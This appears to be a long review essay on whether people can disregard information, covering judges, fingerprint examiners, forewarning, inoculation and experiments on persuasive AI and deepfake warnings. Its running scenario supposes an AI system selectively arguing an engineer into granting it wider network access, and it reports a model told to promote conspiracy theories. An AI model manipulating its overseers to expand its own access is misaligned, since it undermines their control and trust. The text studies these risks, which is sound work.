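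The experiment is famous, but it was small and had no group that sentenced the shoplifter without a number. Random anchors usually have weak effects or none, but calling the total a prosecutor's demand may have made it more influential, because lawyers are used to taking such demands seriously. There is stronger evidence that anchors affect legal decisions in general. In 2021, Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions and found that numbers pulled awards and sentences towards them. But many of those numbers were demands or limits that a judge might sensibly consider.

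### What court records can show

Real cases provide very little evidence about whether judges ignore the information they exclude. A researcher could collect bench trials in which the judge excluded a confession and then convicted the defendant, but the other evidence might have justified the conviction. The researcher would need to compare these trials with similar ones in which the judge never learned of the confession, and courts don't randomly assign which judges learn of one. Prosecutors may also drop a weak case after losing a confession, and a defendant who distrusts the judge may ask for a jury. Judges' written reasons will not help much, because judges will cite only admissible evidence.

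Reversals on appeal are a poor guide too. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count for 1990, when federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials a year and appeal courts reversed only thirty verdicts because of errors over evidence. This could mean that judges rarely make mistakes or that their mistakes can't be detected. An appeal court can tell that a judge wrongly admitted a document, but it can't tell whether a document she rightly excluded still made her doubt a witness.

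Records are more useful when they contain everything the judge was supposed to consider. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study of warrant applications in Utah, examined a random sample and found some cases in which judicial review had clearly failed. A reader can compare an application with the legal standard and see that a judge should have refused it. This shows carelessness or error, but it does not show whether a judge can ignore what she knows.

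### Fingerprint examiners who knew too much

Fingerprint examiners also have to set some information aside. They compare a print from a crime scene with a suspect's and decide whether the same finger made both. A suspect's confession may be strong evidence of guilt, but it doesn't affect whether the two prints match.

In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five experienced fingerprint examiners, each with a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague presented the pair as the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, an error that led to the arrest of an innocent American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. The examiners were told to ignore this background and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one repeated the original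 judgement.

Comparing each examiner's new decision with their earlier one is clever, but examiners sometimes change their minds without hearing a misleading story. Bradford Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months and reported in 2012 that the examiners repeated roughly nine in ten of their matches. Four changes out of five is far more than that rate would predict. But five examiners is a very small sample, and the story of a notorious mistake is an unusually strong reason to doubt a match.

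In a follow-up with six examiners, Dror and Charlton used more ordinary information, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed 4 of 24 earlier decisions when they received such information and 2 of 24 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A larger experiment found no effect on decisions. In 2008, Lisa Hall and Emma Player gave 70 fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police a poor-quality print with a report of either a murder or a forgery. About half of those who read about the murder said the report had affected their analysis, but the two groups reached similar conclusions. Unlike a confession, however, the type of crime does not suggest whether the prints match. Irrelevant information can probably sway examiners when it points to an answer and the print is hard to read, but these studies do not establish how often this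 happens in ordinary casework.

### What training changes

Practice alone does not seem to make people better at disregarding information. Wistrich and colleagues found no reliable sign that judges with more years on the bench did it better, although their groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Judges also get little chance to learn from practice. Nobody tells a judge what she would have awarded if she had never heard the demand, so even after twenty years she may not know whether it still influences her.

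Training probably gives judges more motivation to disregard inadmissible evidence. They know why courts exclude a confession that the police obtained illegally, and most seem willing to acquit a man they have good reason to think is guilty. But the same judges presumably also respected the lawyer-client privilege, and the tape still influenced them. It may matter more whether they had a clear question to answer that did not depend on what they were trying to ignore.

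If that is right, the engineer's expertise in networks should not reassure her much. Her training may help her find mistakes in the AI system's argument, but it gives her no practice at judging as if she had not read that argument. She would do better if her decision depended on something definite, such as whether the system had passed a particular test, than if it depended on her overall impression of whether wider access was safe. An expert's confidence could make matters worse, whereas the judges who wrote that they would withdraw from the case had at least recognised that they might not be able to ignore the tape.

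## Persuasion experiments with a warning beforehand

A judge has usually heard a piece of evidence before she learns that she should ignore it, but the engineer knows before she opens the AI system's argument that it will favour wider network access and is meant to persuade her. Psychologists call this forewarning and have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly by telling students that they are about to hear a message they will disagree with.

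Some warnings give the topic and position of the message, for instance that a speaker will argue for compulsory final-year exams. Others reveal only that the speaker intends to change the listener's mind. The two kinds might work differently. Knowing the position lets a listener start thinking of objections before the message arrives. A listener who knows only the intent can't do that, but reactance may lead her to reject the message, as it may lead a juror to defy a judge.

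### Preparing objections

If people use the time before a message to prepare objections, an earlier warning should protect them better. In *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, Hass and Grady (1975) warned people either ten minutes or just before a message. In *Forewarned and Forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined Hass and Grady's experiment with two others that varied the delay. All three used topics that mattered to the participants, such as a limit on teenage driving or a rise in bus fares. Warned people resisted more when they had two to ten minutes to prepare (d = −0.34; a negative number means further from the speaker's position).

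In one of the three, published in 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran two experiments on what people were thinking during the delay. They told people the topic of the message and the position an expert would take, then had them write down their thoughts before the message arrived. The warned people wrote thoughts that opposed the message and supported their own views. After the message, they were further from the expert's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message. The difference was large in both experiments (d = −0.74 and −0.75), although the second compared only 45 people.

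This is overcorrection by the standard of the three-group design. The writing task may have contributed, since people asked to list their thoughts about a coming speech will probably argue with it more than they otherwise would.

There is also some evidence for reactance. In 1986, Fukada warned some of 93 students that a message was meant to frighten and persuade them. Before the message, the warned students were more worried than the others about someone manipulating their opinions. They resisted the message by thinking of counterarguments while they heard it. Fukada's analysis suggests that their earlier reactance contributed to this. People who resent an attempt to persuade them may look harder for objections.

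Wood and Quinn doubt that reactance explains most of the resistance, because warnings of intent alone produced about as much resistance (d = −0.45) as warnings of topic and position alone (d = −0.42). If reactance were the main cause, warnings of intent should produce the most resistance, since they threaten a person's freedom most openly. The similar results don't rule reactance out, because someone told that a speaker will argue against her view can guess that he wants to change it.

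### Giving way in advance

People warned of a persuasive message sometimes move towards the speaker's position before hearing it. Across 20 studies that measured opinions between the warning and the message, Wood and Quinn found an average shift of d = 0.37 towards the message. The shift was larger when people expected to hear an expert (d = 0.71) or learned that the message had persuaded earlier audiences (d = 0.88), and absent when they expected to hear someone like themselves (d = −0.04).

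When the experimenter cancelled the message, people mostly went back to their old opinion. This suggests that they hadn't changed it because an expert disagreed with them. An expert's disagreement is some evidence that one is wrong, so it could be a sensible reason to change, but it would still have been a reason after the message was cancelled. Two studies also included people who learned about the message but did not expect to hear it, and their opinions did not change significantly. Wood and Quinn conclude that people move toward a speaker's view beforehand so that they won't feel gullible for being persuaded later.

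A warning that emphasizes how persuasive an AI system is could therefore backfire. In *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, Quinn and Wood (2004) raise a similar concern that fraud-prevention warnings stressing people's gullibility may make them more susceptible. The engineer has some protection because the decision matters to her. In three experiments that varied how much the topic affected participants, those with something at stake shifted their views away from the message they expected, while the others' views barely changed.

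### Resistance after the message

Once people had heard the message, the warning usually helped them resist it. The table shows the main results from Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis. Positive numbers mean that warned people were closer to the speaker's position than the comparison group was.

| Warned people after hearing the message | Compared with | Average d | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | Heard it without a warning | −0.38 | 17 |
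| Topic with immediate consequences for them | Heard it without a warning | −0.92 | 6 |
| Topic with little effect on them | Heard it without a warning | −0.01 | 6 |
| Given an unrelated task after the warning | Heard it without a warning | 0.20 | 3 |
| All topics | No warning and no message | 0.21 | 7 |

A d of −0.38 means that about 65 percent of the people who heard the speaker without a warning agreed with him more than the average warned person did. Warnings had this effect mainly when the topic mattered to the listener. The average of −0.92 probably overstates the effect, because it includes two small experiments by Chen and colleagues that found very large effects of −2.31 and −2.70. Without them, the average would be about −0.6.

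When people did an unrelated task, such as a set of puzzles, between the warning and the message, they no longer resisted the message. This suggests that people resist by thinking about the topic, and that a warning does little for someone too busy to think about it. If the engineer reads the system's argument between two meetings, knowing who wrote it may not help her much.

The last row comes closest to measuring residual influence. Warned people still ended up slightly nearer to the speaker's position than people who had heard nothing, so on average the warning weakened the message's effect without eliminating it. Results varied so much between studies that the true average influence could plausibly be zero or quite large. Petty and Cacioppo's participants, who wrote down their thoughts, ended up farther from the speaker's position than the comparison group. In both cases, most people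 were arguing with the message rather than disregarding it in the strict sense, and where they ended up depended on how many objections they found.

In these experiments, the warning also came no more than 15 minutes before the message, so the results don't show whether a warning still protects people months later.

### Warnings before false information

Warnings seem to work less well than corrections against false facts. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy compared the two in *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of 65 studies. Rebuttals after the misinformation had an average effect of r = .38 (d of about 0.8), compared with r = .16 (d of about 0.3) for forewarnings. The two kinds of study may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense because people can learn from a rebuttal which claim is false and why, whereas a general warning leaves them to find the claim themselves.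 Greenspan and Loftus's students had the same difficulty when they learned in a debriefing that they had received misinformation but not which details were false.

In 2010, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang tested whether warnings reduce the continued influence effect, the tendency to keep using information after it has been retracted. Some participants learned about the effect in detail before reading a news story that later retracted one of its facts. The warning reduced their reliance on the retracted fact but did not eliminate it. A vaguer warning, that the media do not always check facts before publishing them, helped less. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation of the event reduced reliance further, but still did not eliminate it.

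Psychologists have also studied warnings in eyewitness experiments, where people see an event, read a misleading account of it and then take a memory test. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 such studies with 59,079 participants, found that the misleading account substantially reduced accuracy (g = 0.735; g is nearly identical to d). Warning people after they read the account significantly reduced this effect.

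A warning before the account can help too. In 1982, Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Elizabeth Loftus found that people resisted the false details better if warned immediately before reading them. Those who were warned also read more slowly, presumably because they were checking the account against what they remembered. They could do this because they had seen the event themselves, unlike someone reading about a warehouse fire.

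### Inoculation

Inoculation goes further than a warning by giving people a weakened form of the argument they will face and a refutation of it. It is named after vaccination, which uses a weakened germ to prepare the body for a real infection. For example, before the engineer reads the AI system's case, a colleague might tell her that it will probably list outages that wider access would have prevented, and that such a list means little unless it also includes the outages that wider access would have caused.

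The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People who have never heard an argument against such a belief have had no practice at defending it. McGuire (1961) compared refutations of possible attacks with further arguments in favour of the belief. He reasoned that people ignore supporting arguments heard alone because they seem obvious, but have a reason to pay attention to them when a refutation shows that the belief is open to attack. He expected the added support to help most against attacks that the refutation had not covered.

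In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculated people resisted a later attack better than people who received no preparation (d = 0.43) or only supporting arguments (d = 0.22). Inoculation worked about as well against new arguments as against those already refuted. This is encouraging because the engineer's colleague cannot predict everything the system will say.

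Some of the protection may come from people's own views coming to mind more easily, as well as from better objections. Pfau, Compton and colleagues followed 443 people through four phases over 54 days and found that counterarguing and having one's view come to mind more easily contributed to resistance in separate but overlapping ways.

Banas and Rains found that inoculation lasted through moderate delays but weakened after about two weeks. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with more than 11,000 people on inoculation against misleading content online. Inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of a game faded sooner. The effects faded largely because people forgot what they had learned, and a reminder restored some of the protection. As in the fame experiments, people were better protected when they remembered why they should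 be careful.

### Better judgement or more distrust

Recent inoculation research focuses on common manipulation techniques, such as emotional language and false dilemmas, so that one lesson can cover many topics. After the lesson, researchers often test whether people find misleading headlines less believable. That test alone can't distinguish someone who has learned to spot misleading headlines from someone who has stopped believing headlines in general.

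In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They found that players became more inclined to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. To take an invented example, suppose a group believes 40 percent of false headlines and 80 percent of true ones before the training, and 25 and 65 percent afterwards. The group believes fewer false headlines, but its ability to tell them from true ones hasn't improved, because the gap is still 40 points.

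Two years later, a larger analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. It combined data from 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that inoculation improved discrimination on average and did not make people more suspicious in general. Although the team included Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who helped to develop modern inoculation, its result deserves more weight because it had far more data than the earlier reanalysis. It doesn't show that every inoculation avoids the problem.

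The older forewarning experiments don't show whether a warning helps people tell good arguments from bad ones, because they count any movement away from the speaker's position as resistance, whether or not he was right. A student who prepares objections to a good argument counts as resisting it, just as she would with a bad one. Her objections may also persist after the experiment, like the one-sided reasons that students invented for the firefighters' success.

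### Arguments without a ready answer

Preparing objections helps only if a person can find good ones. Valli and Nai (2022) report that counterarguing works best when people are motivated and able to process a message. A student can easily think of objections to compulsory exams, and the headlines in inoculation studies contain flaws that researchers can teach people to recognise in a few minutes. But the engineer may face an argument whose flaw depends on how two parts of the network interact, which nobody on her team fully understands.

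Wood and Quinn found no significant sign that warnings worked less well against strong arguments than against weak ones. But they had few studies to compare, and psychologists had written the messages for ordinary students. If an AI system has more knowledge of a subject than its reader, it could answer her objections before she raises them, or leave out the facts she would need to think of them. Inoculation has a similar weakness, because someone has to know what is wrong with an argument before they can prepare the reader for it.

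If the engineer finds no objection to the argument, she can still reject it because she distrusts the system. She doesn't need to understand the argument to do this, so it would work even against a very capable persuader. But she would also reject an accurate report of a serious fault in the network, because she couldn't tell it from a misleading argument.

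## Experiments with persuasive AI systems and labelled fakes

Psychologists wrote most of the messages in the forewarning experiments, and an AI system may be far more persuasive than they were. Researchers have begun to measure the difference and to test whether people are less influenced when they know that an AI system wrote a message or that a video is fake.

### How persuasive the systems are

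*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

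The researchers gave the human persuaders plenty of help. In most groups, the best could win £1,000. Some had done well in an earlier tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research on them. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

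| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Among listeners who had opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so newer models may be more persuasive.

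The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they said more. They replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Groups of persuaders who made more claims also changed more minds, and the number of false claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as the number of true ones. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

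This suggests that the engineer could take an easy precaution by insisting on a short written case from the system and taking her time over it. But Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so they can't say which of the two mattered, and the slower AI still moved people by nearly 10 points.

People also acted on what the AI told them. In the fourth experiment, listeners talked to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

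Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments again for their views, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An engineer who could delay her decision for most of a year might therefore nearly return to her old view. The delay would not help her much if the system tried to persuade her again every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as still to be tested.

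The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and gave them no reason to resist. The 13 points therefore measure the effect on people who were not on their guard.

### Telling readers that an AI wrote it

The simplest way to warn readers about a message is to label it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each read a short message by OpenAI's GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. One group read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another read that it came from a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

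In Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the messages moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their views moved. The average was 9.4 points with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with none. After adjustment for readers' starting views, the gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label could therefore have had a small effect, but it is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the messages' influence.

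When the researchers left out readers who disbelieved their label, the message attributed to AI was 1.8 points less persuasive than the one attributed to a human, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). Older readers responded less to the AI label than to the human one. The comparison with no label is a little weaker than it looks, because 31 percent of readers who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message.

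This result does not show that these readers tried to disregard the message and failed. The word "expert" makes the label sound more like a recommendation than a warning. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages. The fact that college sports brought in $18.9 billion in 2019 is relevant to whether athletes should be paid, whoever wrote the sentence. A reader should allow for the writer having picked evidence for one side, but a human advocate would have done the same. Gallegos and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for more sceptical labels.

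Labels seem to affect belief more when they are on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence mainly if a camera recorded the scene, while a true statistic is still true in AI-generated text.

Some studies of text have also found an effect. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this. It also describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. People probably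 discount text a little in some settings when they think an AI wrote it, but not enough to protect them from a good argument.

### Videos that viewers know are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, gave people a much better reason to disregard what they saw. A deepfake is a video that a computer has generated or altered to show someone doing or saying something they never did. In the first two of three preregistered experiments, with 175 and 275 people, the video appeared to be secretly filmed footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe.

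Before watching, some viewers read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both warnings explained what a deepfake is. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") through 0 ("impossible to say") to 3 ("definitely yes").

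The second experiment also included a real video, with the same script and an actor's own face. The control group's average rating was −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, fake video | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

This experiment compared a control group with two groups that saw the faked confession, one unwarned and one given a specific warning. Without the warning, the confession raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group's. With it, the rise was 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. The first experiment had no unwarned group, but its warned viewers also rated Carter much guiltier than the control group did, at 0.87 against −0.40.

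The warnings also weakened belief in the real confession. This is harmful if the warning is wrong, and a guilty official could exploit it by calling genuine footage fake. The general warning lowered guilt ratings for the fake video about as much as the specific one did, even though it did not make viewers more likely to say the video was fake. It seems to have made them more doubtful of videos in general.

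The most surprising results come from viewers who accepted that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said afterwards that it was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them cited what Carter said in the video as a reason to think him guilty. In the second experiment, 47 people who had received either warning thought the video was fake. Their average rating was 0.43, still significantly above the control group's.

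The third experiment, with 223 people, used a different story, in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess that someone had seen her eating meat. The 30 warned viewers who thought the video was fake averaged 0.67, compared with 2.00 for people who watched a real version without a warning. Everyone heard the confession, so this experiment can't measure residual influence.

Some of these viewers may not have known the video was fake, because Clark and Lewandowsky seem to have counted anyone who answered at least "maybe yes" as knowing it. A person who thinks a confession may be fake can sensibly think the man may be guilty. Many viewers also relied more on what they saw than on the warning. In the first experiment, 62 percent of those who called the video fake mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, while 42 percent mentioned the warning.

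The fictional setting causes another problem. Carter does not exist, so viewers had to decide what was true in a story, where a confession on screen usually means that the character did it. Viewers may have treated the fake as a clue from the storyteller. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out explanations of this kind.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, with 1,250 people in each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash and a local politician's comments on the state of the road. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named the politician as the driver, while a control group did not. The warning said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". It reduced the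 video's influence in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought the politician significantly more likely to be guilty than the control group did.

In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her reduced the video's influence, but the warning helped less when viewers already had a poor opinion of her. Together, the warning and the discrediting introduction removed only about half of the effect that the video had when viewers received no warning and thought the witness was a doctor.

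This is a worse result than Steven Fein got by making mock jurors suspicious, but Fein's jurors wondered why someone had put the information in front of them. The narrator gave viewers reasons to doubt the woman on the screen, who never made the accusation, and told them nothing about whoever had faked the video. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing a warning that explains why someone might have made it. The engineer already has that kind of explanation because she knows the system's goal.

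People can also be warned about AI systems in general. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested such a warning with a misleading article written by AI. According to the 2026 paper, telling readers beforehand that generative AI makes errors did not by itself reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. But it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence. Perhaps readers who expect errors are more willing to accept that they have read one, even if they can't find it themselves.

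### Talking people into conspiracy theories and out again

Corrections also worked well in an experiment with an AI persuader that was allowed to lie. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate how likely it was to be true. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 percent went on to discuss the theory by text with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. The three studies had 2,724 participants in total.

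| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading doubtful theories as at refuting them. When the model argued for a doubtful theory, people rated its arguments as stronger and less adversarial than when it argued against one, and their trust in AI rose more.

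Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have misled them, and had to show that they understood this. They also had a second conversation, with an AI that had read the first and went through each false claim in it. In the first study, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second study, it fell by 14.6 points and ended 3.2 points below.

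Ending below the starting point does not show that the second conversation fully reversed the effect of the first, because it also gave people new facts against the theory. People who heard only the case against a theory ended about 12 points below their starting point in the first study and 13 in the second. Those who had first heard the case in favour finished about 6 and 10 points higher than those who had not, so some of the false case may have continued to influence people after the correction. This evidence is only suggestive, because the corrective AI concentrated on particular false claims while the other argued against the theory as a whole. A better test would give the corrective facts to people who had never heard the false claims.

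Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the correction and report no later follow-up, so we don't know how long the reversal lasted. Participants had also just learned that the AI had misled them, and some may have lowered their ratings to avoid looking gullible. Still, the result fits the debriefing experiment with the stolen camera, in which people gave up a false detail once someone named it. The corrective AI could name every false claim because it had the full transcript and the first model's instructions. The engineer's colleagues will rarely have that much information.

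The third study shows why a list of false claims may not be enough. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, its case for the theories became much weaker, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of conversations and sometimes abandoned the theory as it laid out the facts. But it still raised belief by nearly 5 points on average, and by about 8 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A model that can't invent evidence can still pick suggestive facts and leave out their context. A fact-checker who went through this filtered evidence line by line might find nothing to correct.

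### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments quite reproduces the engineer's situation. She faces a persuader that answers her objections, she knows beforehand that it may be working against her, and she wants her opinion to be the same afterwards.

| Experiments | Group that never heard the message | Reason for distrust given beforehand | Persuader that replies |
|---|---|---|---|
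| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No | No, only a label | No |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | In two of three | Yes | No |
| Spearing and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Costello and colleagues | No | No, only afterwards | Yes |

Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment fairly easily. They could take Hackenburg's design, with its control group and its AI that beat experts, and add a group of listeners whom they warn that the AI may be trying to mislead them and ask to keep their original opinion. They could pay another group to follow the same instruction, like the students who earned $5 for ignoring memory hints. If the paid group resisted much better, that would suggest that the unpaid group could have resisted but didn't much want to.

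Measuring the result would be the difficult part. A listener who has just rated a statement at 40 can obey the instruction by writing 40 again, whatever she now believes. To find out whether the argument had changed her mind, the researchers would need to ask about something she hadn't already answered, such as a related policy, or see what she chose some weeks later without her first answer in front of her. If her job requires only that she write 40 again, she has succeeded, at least for that decision.

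No one has yet run such a test, and the numbers above can't replace it. A conversation with an AI moves people by 13 points, and a warning leaves a little under two fifths of a fake confession's effect, but nothing justifies multiplying the two figures to predict that a warned listener would move by about 5 points. The warning told viewers that one short confession was fake, whereas the engineer may hear dozens of claims, most of them true, and not know which of them mislead.

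Her result could be better or worse. Most participants had little reason to resist, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and Costello and colleagues chose people who were already unsure. The engineer may have firmer views and a strong wish to keep them, and people who want to ignore information seem to do so better. But the AI systems in these experiments argued about public policy and well-known conspiracy theories, which outsiders can look up. If an AI system understands the network better than anyone who could check its argument, there may be nobody who can give her the specific correction that worked so well on the conspiracy theories.

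## Theory of when refusing free information is rational

If a warning only weakens a persuasive argument, the engineer might be safer not reading the AI system's case at all. But in a well-known argument from decision theory, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved this in a note that wasn't published until 1990, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

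### Good's theorem

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a plan to widen the system's access is safe. Granting access is worth +1 to her if the plan is safe and −1 if it is not, while refusing is worth 0. The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Granting access has an expected utility of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so she should refuse. She should grant access only if she thinks the plan is more than 50 percent likely to be safe.

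Now suppose she can run a free test that 90 percent of safe plans and 10 percent of unsafe plans pass. The plan has an 18 percent chance of being safe and passing (0.2 × 0.9), and an 8 percent chance of being unsafe and passing (0.8 × 0.1). If she grants access only after a pass, her expected utility is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. Without the test, it is 0.

The general proof takes four steps:

1. Call the option she would choose without looking her default. Suppose that if she looks, she will learn exactly one of several possible results.
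2. The default's expected utility now is the average of what its expected utility would be after each result, weighted by the probability of that result.
3. Whatever the result, she can still choose the default. The best option at that point is therefore at least as good as the default.
4. This holds for every result, so it also holds on average. Looking and then choosing the best option is at least as good as choosing the default now.

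In symbols, where E is a result and a is an option:

Σ P(E) × max EU(a given E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(a given E)

Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Looking at free information is strictly better than not looking if there is any chance that a result would make the agent prefer something other than the default.

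The theorem is about what she can expect beforehand, so the test might still mislead her, as it does in the 8 percent of cases where an unsafe plan passes. The source doesn't have to be trustworthy either. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, applies the theorem to a gambler who can listen to a free racing tip. The gambler only needs an opinion about how often the tipster is right. If she thinks he knows nothing, she can ignore his tip and be no worse off.

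### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem applies only to information that is free in every sense. Reading takes time, and some knowledge is unwelcome in itself. Schwarz gives the example of someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography but would enjoy the novel less if she first learned who the villain was. Many people at risk of an incurable inherited disease decline a genetic test for a similar reason. Choosing not to know something one could easily find out is called deliberate ignorance. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) recommends it for managing information online, where there is more to read than anyone has time for. This is compatible with Good's theorem because information that takes attention to read isn't free.

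For Good's result to hold, the reasoner must also update by Bayes' theorem and know in advance that she will. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to uncertain evidence, but the extension does not cover someone who gives evidence the wrong weight.

To update correctly, the car buyer must know how the evidence reached her. If she updates on the ten accidents but not on the fact that a rival manufacturer picked them, she is taking the evidence at face value, and the theorem no longer applies.

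The last condition is that nobody reacts to whether she looks, or to a prediction that she will. In another of Schwarz's examples, you can check whether it is raining before you choose between a black box and a white one, though the weather has nothing to do with the boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to check, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. People who check usually leave with $1, compared with $2 for people who don't check. Similarly, an AI system could behave differently if it expects an engineer to read its arguments, because it then has a reason to work on making them persuasive.

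### Caution and imprecise evidence

Some philosophers think that a rational person might refuse free information even when nobody is trying to influence her. One of their arguments starts from the Allais paradox, in which many people make choices that violate expected utility theory. In the paradox, someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
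|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, because both will probably pay nothing and A has the bigger prize. But they prefer D to C, because D guarantees a million. Suppose such a person can find out for free, before choosing, whether the ticket is 11 or lower. In at least one of the two choices, she would rather not find out. If the ticket is higher, A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D. If it is 11 or lower, A is the same gamble as C and B is the same as D, so she no longer has a reason to treat the two choices differently. If she would then take the risk, finding out would lead her to choose C over D, which she now thinks is a mistake. If she would then take the certain million, finding out would lead her to choose B over A, which she also now thinks is a mistake.

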